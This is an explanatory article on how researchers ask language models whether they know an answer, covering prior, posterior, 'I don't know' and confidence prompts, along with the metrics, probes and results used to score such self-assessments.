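# Asking language models whether they know: prior, posterior, "I don't know" and confidence prompts

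## What are the ways of asking a model whether it knows, and how are its replies scored?

Large language models answer many factual questions correctly and others wrongly, usually in the same even tone. One remedy is to ask the model whether it knows, which requires neither retraining nor access to its internals. Research since 2022 has repeatedly used four ways of asking. They differ in whether the check comes before, with or after the answer, and in whether the reply is a word or a number.

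### Why a fluent answer does not show knowledge

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model picks one token, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities used in sampling.

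Nothing in this loop checks whether the model has stored the fact. Some token is always the most probable, and the model replies "I don't know" only when those tokens are more probable than the start of some plausible name. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two questions. Asked for New Zealand's largest city by population, the model answers "Auckland", with a confidence of 1.0 computed from its token probabilities. Asked which horse won the 2013 English Grand National at Aintree, it answers "Numbersixvalor", with a confidence of 0.07. The winner was Auroras Encore; the model's answer looks like a garbling of Numbersixvalverde, which won in 2006. A reader who sees only the two replies can't tell that the second is invented.

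Chen and colleagues partly blame training. Both stages reward a model for producing the text its trainers supply, so it gets little training in saying that it doesn't know.

Most of the work described here uses closed-book question answering, in which the model gets only the question, with no documents, search tool or list of options. Three sets of questions are used repeatedly. TriviaQA comes from trivia enthusiasts, Natural Questions from real Google searches, and PopQA from database facts rephrased as questions. The answers are short, and each depends on a single fact. Chen and colleagues chose such questions because a wrong answer is then more likely to reflect a missing fact than a failure of reasoning.

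### One question, four prompts

The same team compared the four methods on two chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and first reported the results in a June 2024 preprint. Which prompt did best depended largely on the size of the model. The examples here use the team's wording, with the Grand National question as the test item.

The prior prompt comes before any answer exists. It opens "Do you know the answer to the following question honestly?", tells the model to output one word, Yes or No, and then gives the question. If the reply is No, the system abstains after that one call to the model. If it is Yes, a second call asks the plain question and the user sees the reply, which may still be a wrong answer such as "Numbersixvalor". The idea dates back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which trained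 models to predict the probability that they know the answer to a question, without showing them a proposed answer. The paper called this probability P(IK), for "I know", and in early experiments also trained models to state it in words, as a percentage. *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt without training and called this kind of check "priori judgement". Its prompt tells the model to give a short answer if it can and to write "Unknown" if it cannot, all in one reply, so the model never has to give a bare Yes. This difference matters when comparing results. The Yes-or-No form is still in use, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) has a close variant that asks for Yes only if the model knows the answer and is sure of it.

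The posterior prompt reverses the order. A first call asks the plain question and gets "Numbersixvalor". A second call shows the model the question and that answer, and asks whether it is sure the answer is right. The model must reply with one word, Sure or Unsure, and if it replies Unsure, the system withholds the answer. This method always takes two calls. It also descends from the work of Kadavath and colleagues, who showed a model a proposed answer with two lettered options, True and False, and measured the probability it gave to the letter for True. They called this probability P(True). It is graded, whereas Sure and Unsure allow only two values. Kadavath and colleagues also point out that language models typically have no explicit way to tell their own earlier tokens from text someone else supplied, which applies to "Numbersixvalor" in the second call.

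In-context IDK lets the model answer or decline in a single call. The prompt contains a few worked examples, some with answers and some marked as unknown, followed by the new question. Chen and colleagues used four examples. Three have answers (the largest Mediterranean island is Sicily, for instance), and the fourth, "Who leads the Catholic Church?", is marked "Unknow" (the paper's spelling). The model replies with either a short phrase or "Unknow".

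A question marked "Don't know" can be easy for people, because the original method chose these examples by whether the model got them wrong. *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to extract a graph of facts from GPT-3 with as few false ones as possible. Its prompt used ten examples, half of them facts that the model had got wrong, which were labelled "Don't know". *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by an overlapping team, compared this in-context version with two simpler prompts. One asked the model whether it was sure of its claim. The other had no examples, only a sentence telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it was not sure. The simpler prompts take less work to prepare, because worked examples require questions that have reference answers and that the model is already known to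 get wrong.

Verbalized confidence asks for the best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. A threshold then determines whether the system answers or abstains. If the reply is "Numbersixvalor" and 0.7, the system answers at a threshold of 0.5 and abstains at 0.9. Chen and colleagues searched their training questions for the best threshold. The prompt comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023). They tried it in one step, with the guess and number in the same reply, and in two steps, with the number in a second call. They also let models choose among phrases such as "Almost certain" and converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people. In every variant, the model generates its confidence as text, token by token, just as it generates the answer. This stated confidence may differ from the probability the model gave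 to the answer's tokens. The 0.07 for the Grand National came from those token probabilities.

### Which questions count as known

To score the replies, researchers must first decide which questions the model should have abstained on. They usually base this on the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues, for example, asked a model each question directly and counted the question as known to that model if the answer matched the reference, and as unknown otherwise.

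The split between known and unknown questions depends on the model and the source of the questions. In samples of 2,000 questions from each dataset, the share of known questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 45.2% on TriviaQA, 16.6% on Natural Questions and 21.7% on PopQA. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the shares were 52.0%, 21.9% and 23.5%. A fixed list of "hard questions" therefore cannot serve as the unknown set for two different models.

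The definition is practical but crude, partly because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. If the guess with a confidence of 0.07 had happened to be the right horse, the question would have counted as known. Kadavath and colleagues used a finer measure for part of their work. They sampled 30 answers to each question, calculated the share that were correct, and for some of their scores counted the question as known when that share exceeded one half. This reduces the effect of rare lucky guesses, but it doesn't help with questions that are easy to guess. A footnote credits Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite whole number between 1 and 100, which a model picking numbers at random will get right about three times in four.

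Grading probably introduces more error. Exact match counts a correct answer as wrong if its wording differs from the reference. Ren and colleagues graded ChatGPT this way and found 33.4% of its answers to Natural Questions correct. In the *LM vs LM* experiments, Cohen and colleagues accepted any reply that contained the reference answer or one of its aliases, checked the rejected replies by hand, and got 53.3%. The two teams used different versions of ChatGPT, different samples and different prompts, so grading may not explain the whole gap. But Ren and colleagues also report a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the same answers get 45.3% on it, which suggests that many of them nearly matched the reference. Tian and colleagues avoided the problem by having GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judge whether two answers meant the same thing. Without such checks, a correct answer in unexpected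 words is counted as unknown, and the model then loses credit for expressing confidence in it.

A model may answer wrongly because it has no information, or because its training text contained a false statement. Cohen and colleagues, in the paper on crawling, say that they do not separate the two, and Chen and colleagues list this among their limitations. Under the scoring, the model should abstain in both cases. But it may have learned the false statement as firmly as any true one, and then it is unclear what asking about its certainty could reveal.

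### Knowledge that depends on the wording, and questions nobody can answer

A model that fails one question about a fact may still know it, since a different wording might have drawn out the correct answer. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. For a piece of knowledge k, Q is the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it, and T is the subset that someone has tested. P is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, and ε is the cutoff at which that probability is high enough.

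| Type of knowledge | Condition | Example in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | P > ε for every pair in T | The model denies that the earth is flat, even after a passage of misinformation |
| Prompt-sensitive known | P > ε for some pair in Q, P < ε for some pair in T | The misinformation makes it agree; a request to think step by step restores the right answer |
| Model-specific unknown | P < ε for every pair in Q, though people know the answer | Asked who is US president after the 2024 election, it names Joe Biden |
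| Model-agnostic unknown | Q is empty | Asked when Neil Armstrong set foot on Mars, it gives a date |

Three nested boundaries separate the types of knowledge. The outward boundary contains only the first type, which is knowledge that testing has confirmed under every wording tried. The parametric boundary contains everything stored in the model's parameters, so it also includes the second type. The universal boundary contains everything people know.

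Chen and colleagues use a single wording per question, so in these terms their known set is an outward boundary, and their unknown set mixes prompt-sensitive with model-specific cases. This affects scoring because a new prompt alone can elicit a correct answer that the model didn't give to the plain question. They give credit when this happens.

The Armstrong question in the last row of the table shows a false premise more than a limit of human knowledge, because people can answer it by saying that he never went to Mars. It is still useful to distinguish questions nobody can answer from questions a particular model can't answer. The questions in TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA come with reference answers, so an abstention there concerns a gap in that model's knowledge. A model could do well on a test of unanswerable questions by spotting peculiar ones, but that skill wouldn't help with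 the Grand National question, which is ordinary and only requires a name the model lacks.

### Counting what a prompt saves and what it costs

Chen and colleagues score each method with two rates and their average. The known-kept rate, K, is the share of known questions that the model still answers correctly. The unknown-caught rate, U, is the share of unknown questions on which it abstains or, under the allowance just described, now answers correctly. The balanced score, S, is (K + U)/2.

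Suppose there are 100 questions, of which the model knows 40. Three policies, the third with invented figures, come out as follows.

| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstains on known | Abstains on unknown | K | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Mixed | 32 | 24 | 8 | 36 | 80% | 60% | 70% |

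Both extremes score 50%, and so does abstaining on a random fraction of questions, because this lowers K as much as it raises U. When abstentions are the only change, S equals 50% plus half the difference between the abstention rate on unknown questions and the rate on known ones. For the mixed policy, those rates are 60% and 20%, a difference of 40 points, so S is 70%. A score near 50% therefore means that the model's abstentions carry almost no information, however often it abstains.

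The mixed policy loses 8 right answers and prevents 36 wrong ones, or 4.5 wrong answers prevented for each right answer lost. This ratio depends on the mix of questions as well as on K and U. With the same K and U but only 10 known questions in 100, the policy would lose 2 right answers and prevent 54 wrong ones.

Other teams report other numbers. Cohen and colleagues, in *LM vs LM*, treat a rejected claim as a detection and give its precision and recall. Their recall is U. Their precision is the share of rejections that hit a wrong answer, which for the mixed policy is 36 out of 44, or 82%. If a is the share of known questions and P now stands for precision, K follows from the rest:

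K = 1 − ((1 − a)/a) × U × (1/P − 1)

For the toy case this gives 1 − 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.222, which is 0.8, as it should be. Ren and colleagues report how often the model gives up, here 44%, and how often it is right when it answers, here 32 out of 56, or 57%. The rate of giving up is uninformative alone, because the model could have given up on any 44 questions.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

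K and U describe decisions. A method that yields a number allows two further measurements, and results on them often diverge.

Discrimination is how well the number separates known from unknown questions, whatever the threshold. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen known question has a higher number than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

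A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, so a perfect score is zero. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and take absolute gaps, while Tian and colleagues describe squared gaps weighted by bin size, so ECE figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

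The toy case shows that a signal can do well on ranking and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Signal A gives 0.99 to each of the 40 known questions and 0.90 to each of the 60 unknown ones. It ranks them perfectly, so its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.95 separates the two groups without error. But it is very overconfident on the unknown questions. With each value in its own bin and absolute gaps, its ECE is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.90, or about 0.54, and its Brier score is about 0.49. Signal B gives 0.40 to every question. Since 40% of the answers are right, its ECE is zero, and its Brier score is 0.24, better than signal A's. But its AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold can separate the known questions from the unknown ones.

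Tian and colleagues also point out in a footnote that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always states 50% confidence has a perfect ECE. Their tables therefore also report AUC, which here means the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, not AUROC. Chen and colleagues found the opposite problem, good ranking with bad calibration, in the smaller Llama 2. They used the length-adjusted product of each answer's token probabilities as its confidence. On PopQA, this measure had an AUROC of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.57.

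A bare Yes or Sure has no threshold to adjust, so it gives a single pair of K and U. When the prompt changes only which answers the system withholds, the AUROC of that two-valued reply is exactly (K + U)/2. The balanced score of a Yes-or-No prompt is therefore a measure of discrimination, but only for the word the model output. The model may have put 51% or 99% of its probability on Yes, and the score omits that difference, even though using it might rank the questions better.

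### Putting a price on wrong answers

S gives K and U equal weight. Somebody looking up a film title for a quiz and somebody checking the dose of a drug would not. A simple way to bring in the stakes is to award one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention, and a penalty of L points for a wrong answer. With a as the share of known questions, the expected score per question is

aK − L(1 − a)(1 − U).

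The first term counts the right answers that the model still gives, and the second penalizes the unknown questions that it still answers. The formula assumes that the model either answers a known question correctly or abstains. It also gives no credit for newly correct answers, so it slightly understates the score when U includes them.

In the toy case, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer, always answering scores 0.40 − 0.60L, always abstaining scores 0, and the mixed policy scores 0.32 − 0.24L. With no penalty, always answering scores highest. At L = 1, it scores −0.20 and the mixed policy scores 0.08. At L = 2, the mixed policy scores −0.16, so always abstaining is better. The mixed policy beats both alternatives only for penalties between 0.22 and 1.33. The lower limit is the earlier ratio of right answers lost to wrong answers prevented, 8 to 36. The upper limit is the ratio of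 right to wrong answers among those the policy still gives, 32 to 24.

The ranking of two policies with the same S can change with L. For example, a policy with K at 60% and U at 80% is more cautious than the mixed policy above but also has an S of 70%. It scores lower than the mixed policy at L = 0.5 (0.18 against 0.20) but higher at L = 1 (0.12 against 0.08).

The formula also shows why calibration is useful. Giving an answer that is correct with probability p has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is above zero when p exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 0.5 for L = 1 and 0.75 for L = 3. A system can compare a calibrated confidence directly with the threshold. If it did the same with Signal A at L = 1, it would answer every question, including the 60 it gets wrong, because even 0.90 is above 0.5. Using Signal A well would first require finding a better threshold on questions with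 reference answers.

The share of questions a model knows can matter as much as the prompt. Suppose the mixed policy's rates, 80% and 60%, held for the smaller Llama 2 on the real question sets. With L = 1, the policy would earn 0.14 per question on TriviaQA, where the model knows 45.2% of the answers. On Natural Questions, where the model knows 16.6%, it would earn −0.20, less than a system that never answered, even though S would still be 70%.

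## Can a model tell, before answering, whether it knows?

A prior prompt gives the model a question but no answer to check. The model converts the prompt to tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the output of the layer below to compute a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The last layer's hidden state at the last token sets the probabilities for the next token. Greedy decoding outputs Yes if Yes is more probable than No. With the Grand National question, all this happens before any horse's name appears in the text, so the reply can only reflect what the model computed while reading the question: how familiar the event is, how obscure the detail looks, or perhaps a trace of the answer itself.

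Because a model's answers are sampled, it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, but a confidence estimate fixed beforehand is the same for both. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why its confidence estimates separate right answers from wrong ones less well when they are made before the answer.

Estimating confidence before the model answers saves time and compute. With Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the same work obtained an estimate within 25 to 44 milliseconds of receiving the question, while an estimate made after the full response took tens to hundreds of seconds. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, reports that asking for confidence after an answer takes 2.3 to 2.5 times the resources of asking before. The saving matters most when the model writes out long reasoning.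 Asking first saves only a few tokens on a two-word answer, and it adds an extra call whenever the model replies Yes.

If the model answers No, the system can abstain, pass the question to a larger model, or use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. In the last case, the prior prompt triggers a search only when the model needs one. Researchers still use prompts of this kind. *Beyond Calibration* (October 2026) asks the model for its likelihood of success, from 0 to 100%, and tells it not to attempt the problem.

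### One prompt, opposite errors

In a 2023 preprint, revised in 2024, Ren and colleagues compared five models on 500 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts). The models were OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3), ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. The team counted "Unknown" and similar replies to its prior prompt as giving up. They also asked each question plainly in a separate prompt, and used those replies to determine which questions the model knew.

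On Natural Questions, GPT-4 gave up on 15.2% of the questions, although only 34.6% of its answers were right. On HotpotQA, ChatGPT gave up on 78.4% of the questions, and 20.8% of its answers were right. Calculating K and U also requires each model's accuracy on the questions it did not give up on, which was 39.15% for GPT-4 and 31.48% for ChatGPT. Each dataset had 500 questions, so the percentages convert to whole counts.

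| Step | GPT-4, Natural Questions | ChatGPT, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown questions | 173 and 327 | 104 and 396 |
| Gave up | 76 | 392 |
| Kept | 424 | 108 |
| Kept and right | 39.15% of 424 = 166 | 31.48% of 108 = 34 |
| Known but gave up | 173 − 166 = 7 | 104 − 34 = 70 |
| Unknown and gave up | 76 − 7 = 69 | 392 − 70 = 322 |
| K | 166/173 = 96% | 34/104 = 33% |
| U | 69/327 = 21% | 322/396 = 81% |

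The same prompt thus failed in opposite directions. It filtered out almost none of GPT-4's right answers but missed 258 wrong ones. With ChatGPT, it caught four in five wrong answers but also rejected two thirds of the right ones. Yet the balanced scores are almost equal, at 59% and 57%. The table below applies the same conversion to all fifteen combinations of model and dataset to show how general this is. Each cell gives K, U and S in percent.

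| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 85 / 35 / 60 | 95 / 13 / 54 | 85 / 40 / 62 |
| ChatGPT | 54 / 63 / 59 | 82 / 41 / 62 | 33 / 81 / 57 |
| GPT-4 | 96 / 21 / 59 | 94 / 17 / 55 | 68 / 64 / 66 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 99 / 8 / 53 | 98 / 7 / 53 | 82 / 27 / 55 |
| Mistral (7B) | 71 / 52 / 62 | 84 / 45 / 65 | 65 / 67 / 66 |

K runs from 33% to 99% and U from 7% to 81%, while S stays between 53% and 66%. The models differed greatly in how readily they gave up, but much less in how well they chose which questions to give up on. The prior-prompt figures don't support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the closed models were better at perceiving the limits of their knowledge. Mistral has the highest S on all three datasets, though its lead over GPT-4 on HotpotQA is negligible, and with only 54 known questions there, a few points either way could be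 noise. (The paper also prints a second, more cautious set of figures for Mistral on Natural Questions, with a K of 50% and a U of 72% but almost the same S.) The team reported accuracy on kept questions, which favours models that know more to begin with.

Exact-match grading probably makes GPT-4 look worse than it was, since its score on Natural Questions rises from 34.6% to 48.7% with partial credit. But under exact-match grading, if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, both GPT-4 and ChatGPT would do worse than a system that never answered, which would score zero. GPT-4 would earn 166 points and lose 258, and ChatGPT would earn 34 and lose 74.

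The team also showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was correct. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 approved 90.2% of its answers, and 38.9% of its verdicts were correct. On HotpotQA, ChatGPT approved 66.8% of its answers, and 43.1% of its verdicts were correct. The denominator for verdict accuracy seems to vary between rows. In one row, Llama 2, given documents written by ChatGPT, answered 33.4% of the questions correctly but approved only 5.0% of its answers. Even if every approved answer were right, Llama 2 would have failed to approve correct answers to 28.4% of the questions, so its verdict accuracy over all 500 questions could not exceed 71.6%. The paper reports 87.88%. The count may exclude replies of "Unknown", which the prompt allowed. Comparisons between rows are therefore unreliable, particularly where Llama 2 had documents.

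### Documents change the judgement, sometimes for the wrong reason

In a second round, Ren and colleagues put ten documents in the prompt and asked again whether the model could answer. They report that this made the models' judgements more accurate. Converted to S, the results are mixed. With passages from a search system trained on each dataset, ChatGPT's score on HotpotQA rose from 57% to 68%, and GPT-4's fell from 66% to 62%. (A known question here is one that the model answers correctly with the documents.)

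Experiments with deliberately useless documents help show what the prior prompt measures. When GPT-4 was given random Wikipedia passages that did not contain the answer, its accuracy on Natural Questions barely changed, from 34.6% without documents to 34.4%, but its give-up rate rose from 15.2% to 71.4%. K fell from 96% to 47% and U rose from 21% to 81%. Since GPT-4 could still answer almost as well, the irrelevant text must have made it more cautious. Passages on the right topic but without the answer cut its accuracy to 21.6%. It was then right on 24.5% of the questions it had given up on and 19.7% of the rest, so its abstentions were no better than random.

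The obvious practical use is to search only when the model replies "Unknown". The team tried this with ChatGPT on Natural Questions, and it gave lower accuracy than always searching. This is probably because ChatGPT chose to answer 213 questions without documents and got 122 of them wrong. In a second version, ChatGPT judged whether it could answer with the documents already in the prompt, and used them for the answer only if it still judged the question too hard. This did better than always using the documents, but it saves no searches because the system has to search before ChatGPT makes the judgement.

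### Reading the probability of Yes

A one-word reply hides how close the decision was. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can read them instead. Chen and Varoquaux (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, ask the model to reply only Yes or No to whether it can answer a question accurately, and then stop before it replies. They take the scores z that the last hidden state gives to the two words and compute

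P(Yes) = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No)).

This takes a single pass over the prompt and, unlike Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), needs no training. The operator can also set a threshold, which can help even with a model that leans towards Yes on every question.

The pair also propose a refinement called Internal Confidence. The formula for P(Yes) works on any hidden state, so they apply it at every layer and at every prompt token after the question. For Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, the best-ranking value came from layer 27, several tokens before the end of the prompt. The best spot differs between models and tasks, and finding it requires labelled questions, so they instead centre the method on the last token and last layer and average the surrounding values. The weights shrink as exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the centre. If neighbouring layers are one step apart, the last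 layer gets 72% of the weight, the one below it 27% and all the others about 1%, and the weights across tokens follow the same pattern. The plain P(Yes), which is the value at the last token and last layer, therefore makes up about half of the final score.

They tested three models on TriviaQA, on SciQ (science questions) and on GSM8K (school maths word problems). The table gives the AUROC of P(Yes), then that of Internal Confidence.

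| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 0.58, 0.56 | 0.59, 0.57 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.51, 0.56 | 0.62, 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 0.63, 0.69 | 0.61, 0.65 | 0.55, 0.63 |

Averaging helped the two larger models, especially Qwen2.5, but made no difference for Phi-3. The best result, 0.69, is still far from reliable. On GSM8K, a cruder measure beat both methods for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.66. It adds up how improbable each token of the question is according to the model, without asking the model anything. This sum grows with the length of the question, so the measure may largely be identifying long problems.

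Chen and Varoquaux also used Internal Confidence to decide when to search. Phi-3 answered TriviaQA questions from memory when its score was above a threshold and used web search results otherwise. In a second test, questions with low scores went to Llama 3.1. In both tests, they found a range of thresholds that reduced the number of searches or calls to Llama 3.1 without lowering accuracy. An operator can adjust this threshold, but can't similarly adjust when ChatGPT answers "Unknown" in the earlier experiment. Phi-3's score on TriviaQA had an AUROC of only 0.56, though, so using it probably worked little better than skipping the same number of searches at random.

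### Skipping the question about knowledge

If the useful information is in the hidden states, we don't need to ask the model whether it knows. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts whether the answer will be right. In *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the middle-layer state at the last token of the question, using 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly and 1,000 that it got wrong.

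They report alignment, the share of questions on which the probe's prediction matches the outcome. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, alignment was 73.8%, but a probe that always predicted failure would have scored 72.5%, because the model got that share of the questions wrong. The probe did not beat this baseline by more than 1.3 points on Natural Questions for any of the four models they tested.

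K and U are more informative than alignment. Llama 3 answered 27.53% of the questions correctly. The probe wrongly predicted failure on 18.18% of all questions and wrongly predicted success on 8.02%. So K is (27.53 − 18.18)/27.53, or 34%, U is 1 − 8.02/72.47, or 89%, and S is 61%. On HotpotQA, alignment was again close to the baseline (78.6% against 78.4%), but K was 63%, U was 83% and S was 73%, so the probe had learned something that the alignment score didn't show.

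A probe trained and tested on the same kind of question might only be detecting hard questions, which would tell us little about what this particular model knows. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) checks for this by comparing a very simple probe with a classifier that has no access to the model's hidden states. The probe averages the hidden states separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. It then scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along the line from the average for wrong answers to the average for right ones. The classifier uses only a numerical summary of the question's text, made by a separate OpenAI model.

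On TriviaQA, where both classifiers were trained, the text-only classifier did better than the hidden-state classifier for five of the six models. Much of what looks like self-knowledge on a familiar dataset can therefore come from the question alone. The hidden-state classifier did better on new kinds of question. Its AUROCs were 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city is in, against 0.66 to 0.71 for the text-only classifier, and 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth years of notable people, against 0.58 to 0.72. This is better evidence that the hidden states carry information about the model's own knowledge. The advantage didn't extend to GSM8K, where no method scored much above 0.60. The training data may be the reason, since *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes directly on maths and coding problems and could predict success well enough to route questions between models.

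The team also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. On TriviaQA, these stated confidences had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.64, compared with 0.73 to 0.83 for the probe, so they left out much of the information in the hidden states. On simple arithmetic, however, the stated confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a higher AUROC than the probe (0.91 against 0.84). Some models also replied "I don't know" without being invited to, and the probe gave those questions its lowest scores. The state that the probe detects may therefore also influence whether a model abstains, though a correlation can't establish that.

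Kale found a similar gap in five open models. On factual questions, probes used before the model answered had an AUROC about 0.11 higher than the model's stated percentages. Training a predictor to imitate the scores of a probe that had seen the finished answer raised the average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73, and the predictor still took only the question as input.

Users of closed models can't see hidden states, so Kale could use only the stated percentage for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both tested in 2026. On questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, the percentage's AUROC was 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude. The prompt may have lowered these scores, since it instructs the model to consider the number of steps and possible failure modes, which suits a maths problem better than a factual question. Claude's percentages were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.07, but separated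 known from unknown questions only moderately well.

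## Can a model judge an answer it has already given?

A posterior prompt gives the model an answer to check, such as "Numbersixvalor" for the Grand National question. The program puts the question and that name in a second prompt, which the model processes from the start, so the hidden state behind its judgment can draw on the tokens of both. The task changes from recall to recognition. A model that can't produce "Auroras Encore" may still detect that "Numbersixvalor" matches no horse in its training text. It may also repeat its mistake, because the association that produced the name is still in its parameters.

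The program includes only the text of the answer in the second prompt, not the confidence of 0.07 that the model gave this name in the first call, so the model has to work out again how plausible the name is.

### A word or a probability

The verdict can be a word, such as Sure or Unsure, or the program can read the probabilities behind the word. With the options True and False, it computes

P(True) = p_True / (p_True + p_False),

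where the two terms on the right are the probabilities of the next token. Greedy decoding picks True whenever this value exceeds 0.5, so the word shows only which side of one half the value fell on.

A test of Qwen3-8B in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* shows how much a written verdict can hide. After further training on maths problems, the model answered 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, ten times each. It got 34.7% right, but when asked whether its answers were correct, it gave an average P(True) of 0.981. That average is only 0.019 below 1, and any answer with a P(True) below 0.5 is more than 0.5 below 1, so at most 3.8% of the answers can have been below 0.5. Even if all of those were wrong, a written verdict would have caught no more than 6% of the wrong answers, for a balanced score of at most 53%. Yet P(True) had an AUROC of 0.927, because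 the right answers mostly got slightly higher values than the wrong ones. A threshold far above 0.5 could have separated many of them.

This matters for older results in which models approved almost every answer. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted 90.2% of its answers, and in experiments by Chen and colleagues, the larger Llama 2 replied "Sure" to nearly every answer. The models' one-word verdicts were of little use, but the probabilities they assigned to those words might have been more informative.

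### The True/False experiments of 2022

Kadavath and colleagues first tried replacing the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", but accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against choosing that option. They then used a True/False format, which worked better. For each question, they took the correct option and a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked about each separately. The largest model's probabilities were close to the actual frequencies, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

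The models were worse at judging answers they had generated themselves. The team tested this on trivia, arithmetic, school maths, short programs and LAMBADA, a set of passages with the last word missing. Without worked examples, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. One likely reason is that a model's own wrong answers tend to be ones it rates as plausible, whereas a random wrong option is often easy to rule out. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

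Including twenty worked examples in the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC. The team drew these examples from the same test sets as the questions. These conditions were favourable, since someone using a model in practice may not have similar graded examples.

Another version of the prompt includes several of the model's own answers before the one it has to judge. For the third US president, the prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas" (Thomas Jefferson twice, and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each), and the model then has to say whether James Monroe is right. The list shows the model which alternatives it produces and, roughly, how often. This improved judgements on all the short-answer tasks and helped less on programs and school maths, where the answers are long. It also requires generating five answers per question instead of one.

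Larger models did better on most measures. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than answers overall, and this gap widened with model size. The team took this as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. Their finding about smaller models' answers complicates that interpretation, because a stronger model's mistakes are also harder to spot.

These were mostly base models, trained only to continue text. Chat models are trained further on conversations and human preferences, which appears to make P(True) less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and chat versions of six open models by asking about every option in a set of multiple-choice questions. The average ECE of P(True) was 0.10 for the base versions and 0.29 for the chat versions in their usual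 format.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen something similar in a brief test of their own chat-trained model on other tasks, and largely fixed its calibration by raising the temperature to 2.5. With two options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a P(True) of 0.98 becomes 0.83. The answers keep the same ranking, and each P(True) stays on the same side of 0.5. Changing the temperature can therefore improve calibration without changing any written verdicts under greedy decoding.

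### Their trained predictor, P(IK)

The model estimates the same paper's P(IK) before it answers, and this requires training. The team added an extra output to the model for this estimate and fine-tuned the whole model. If 20 of the model's 30 sampled answers to a question were right, the training set contained 20 copies of that question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

The table gives results for the largest model. In the first case, the team trained it only on TriviaQA. In the second, they also used arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming. Neither training set included GSM8K.

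| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
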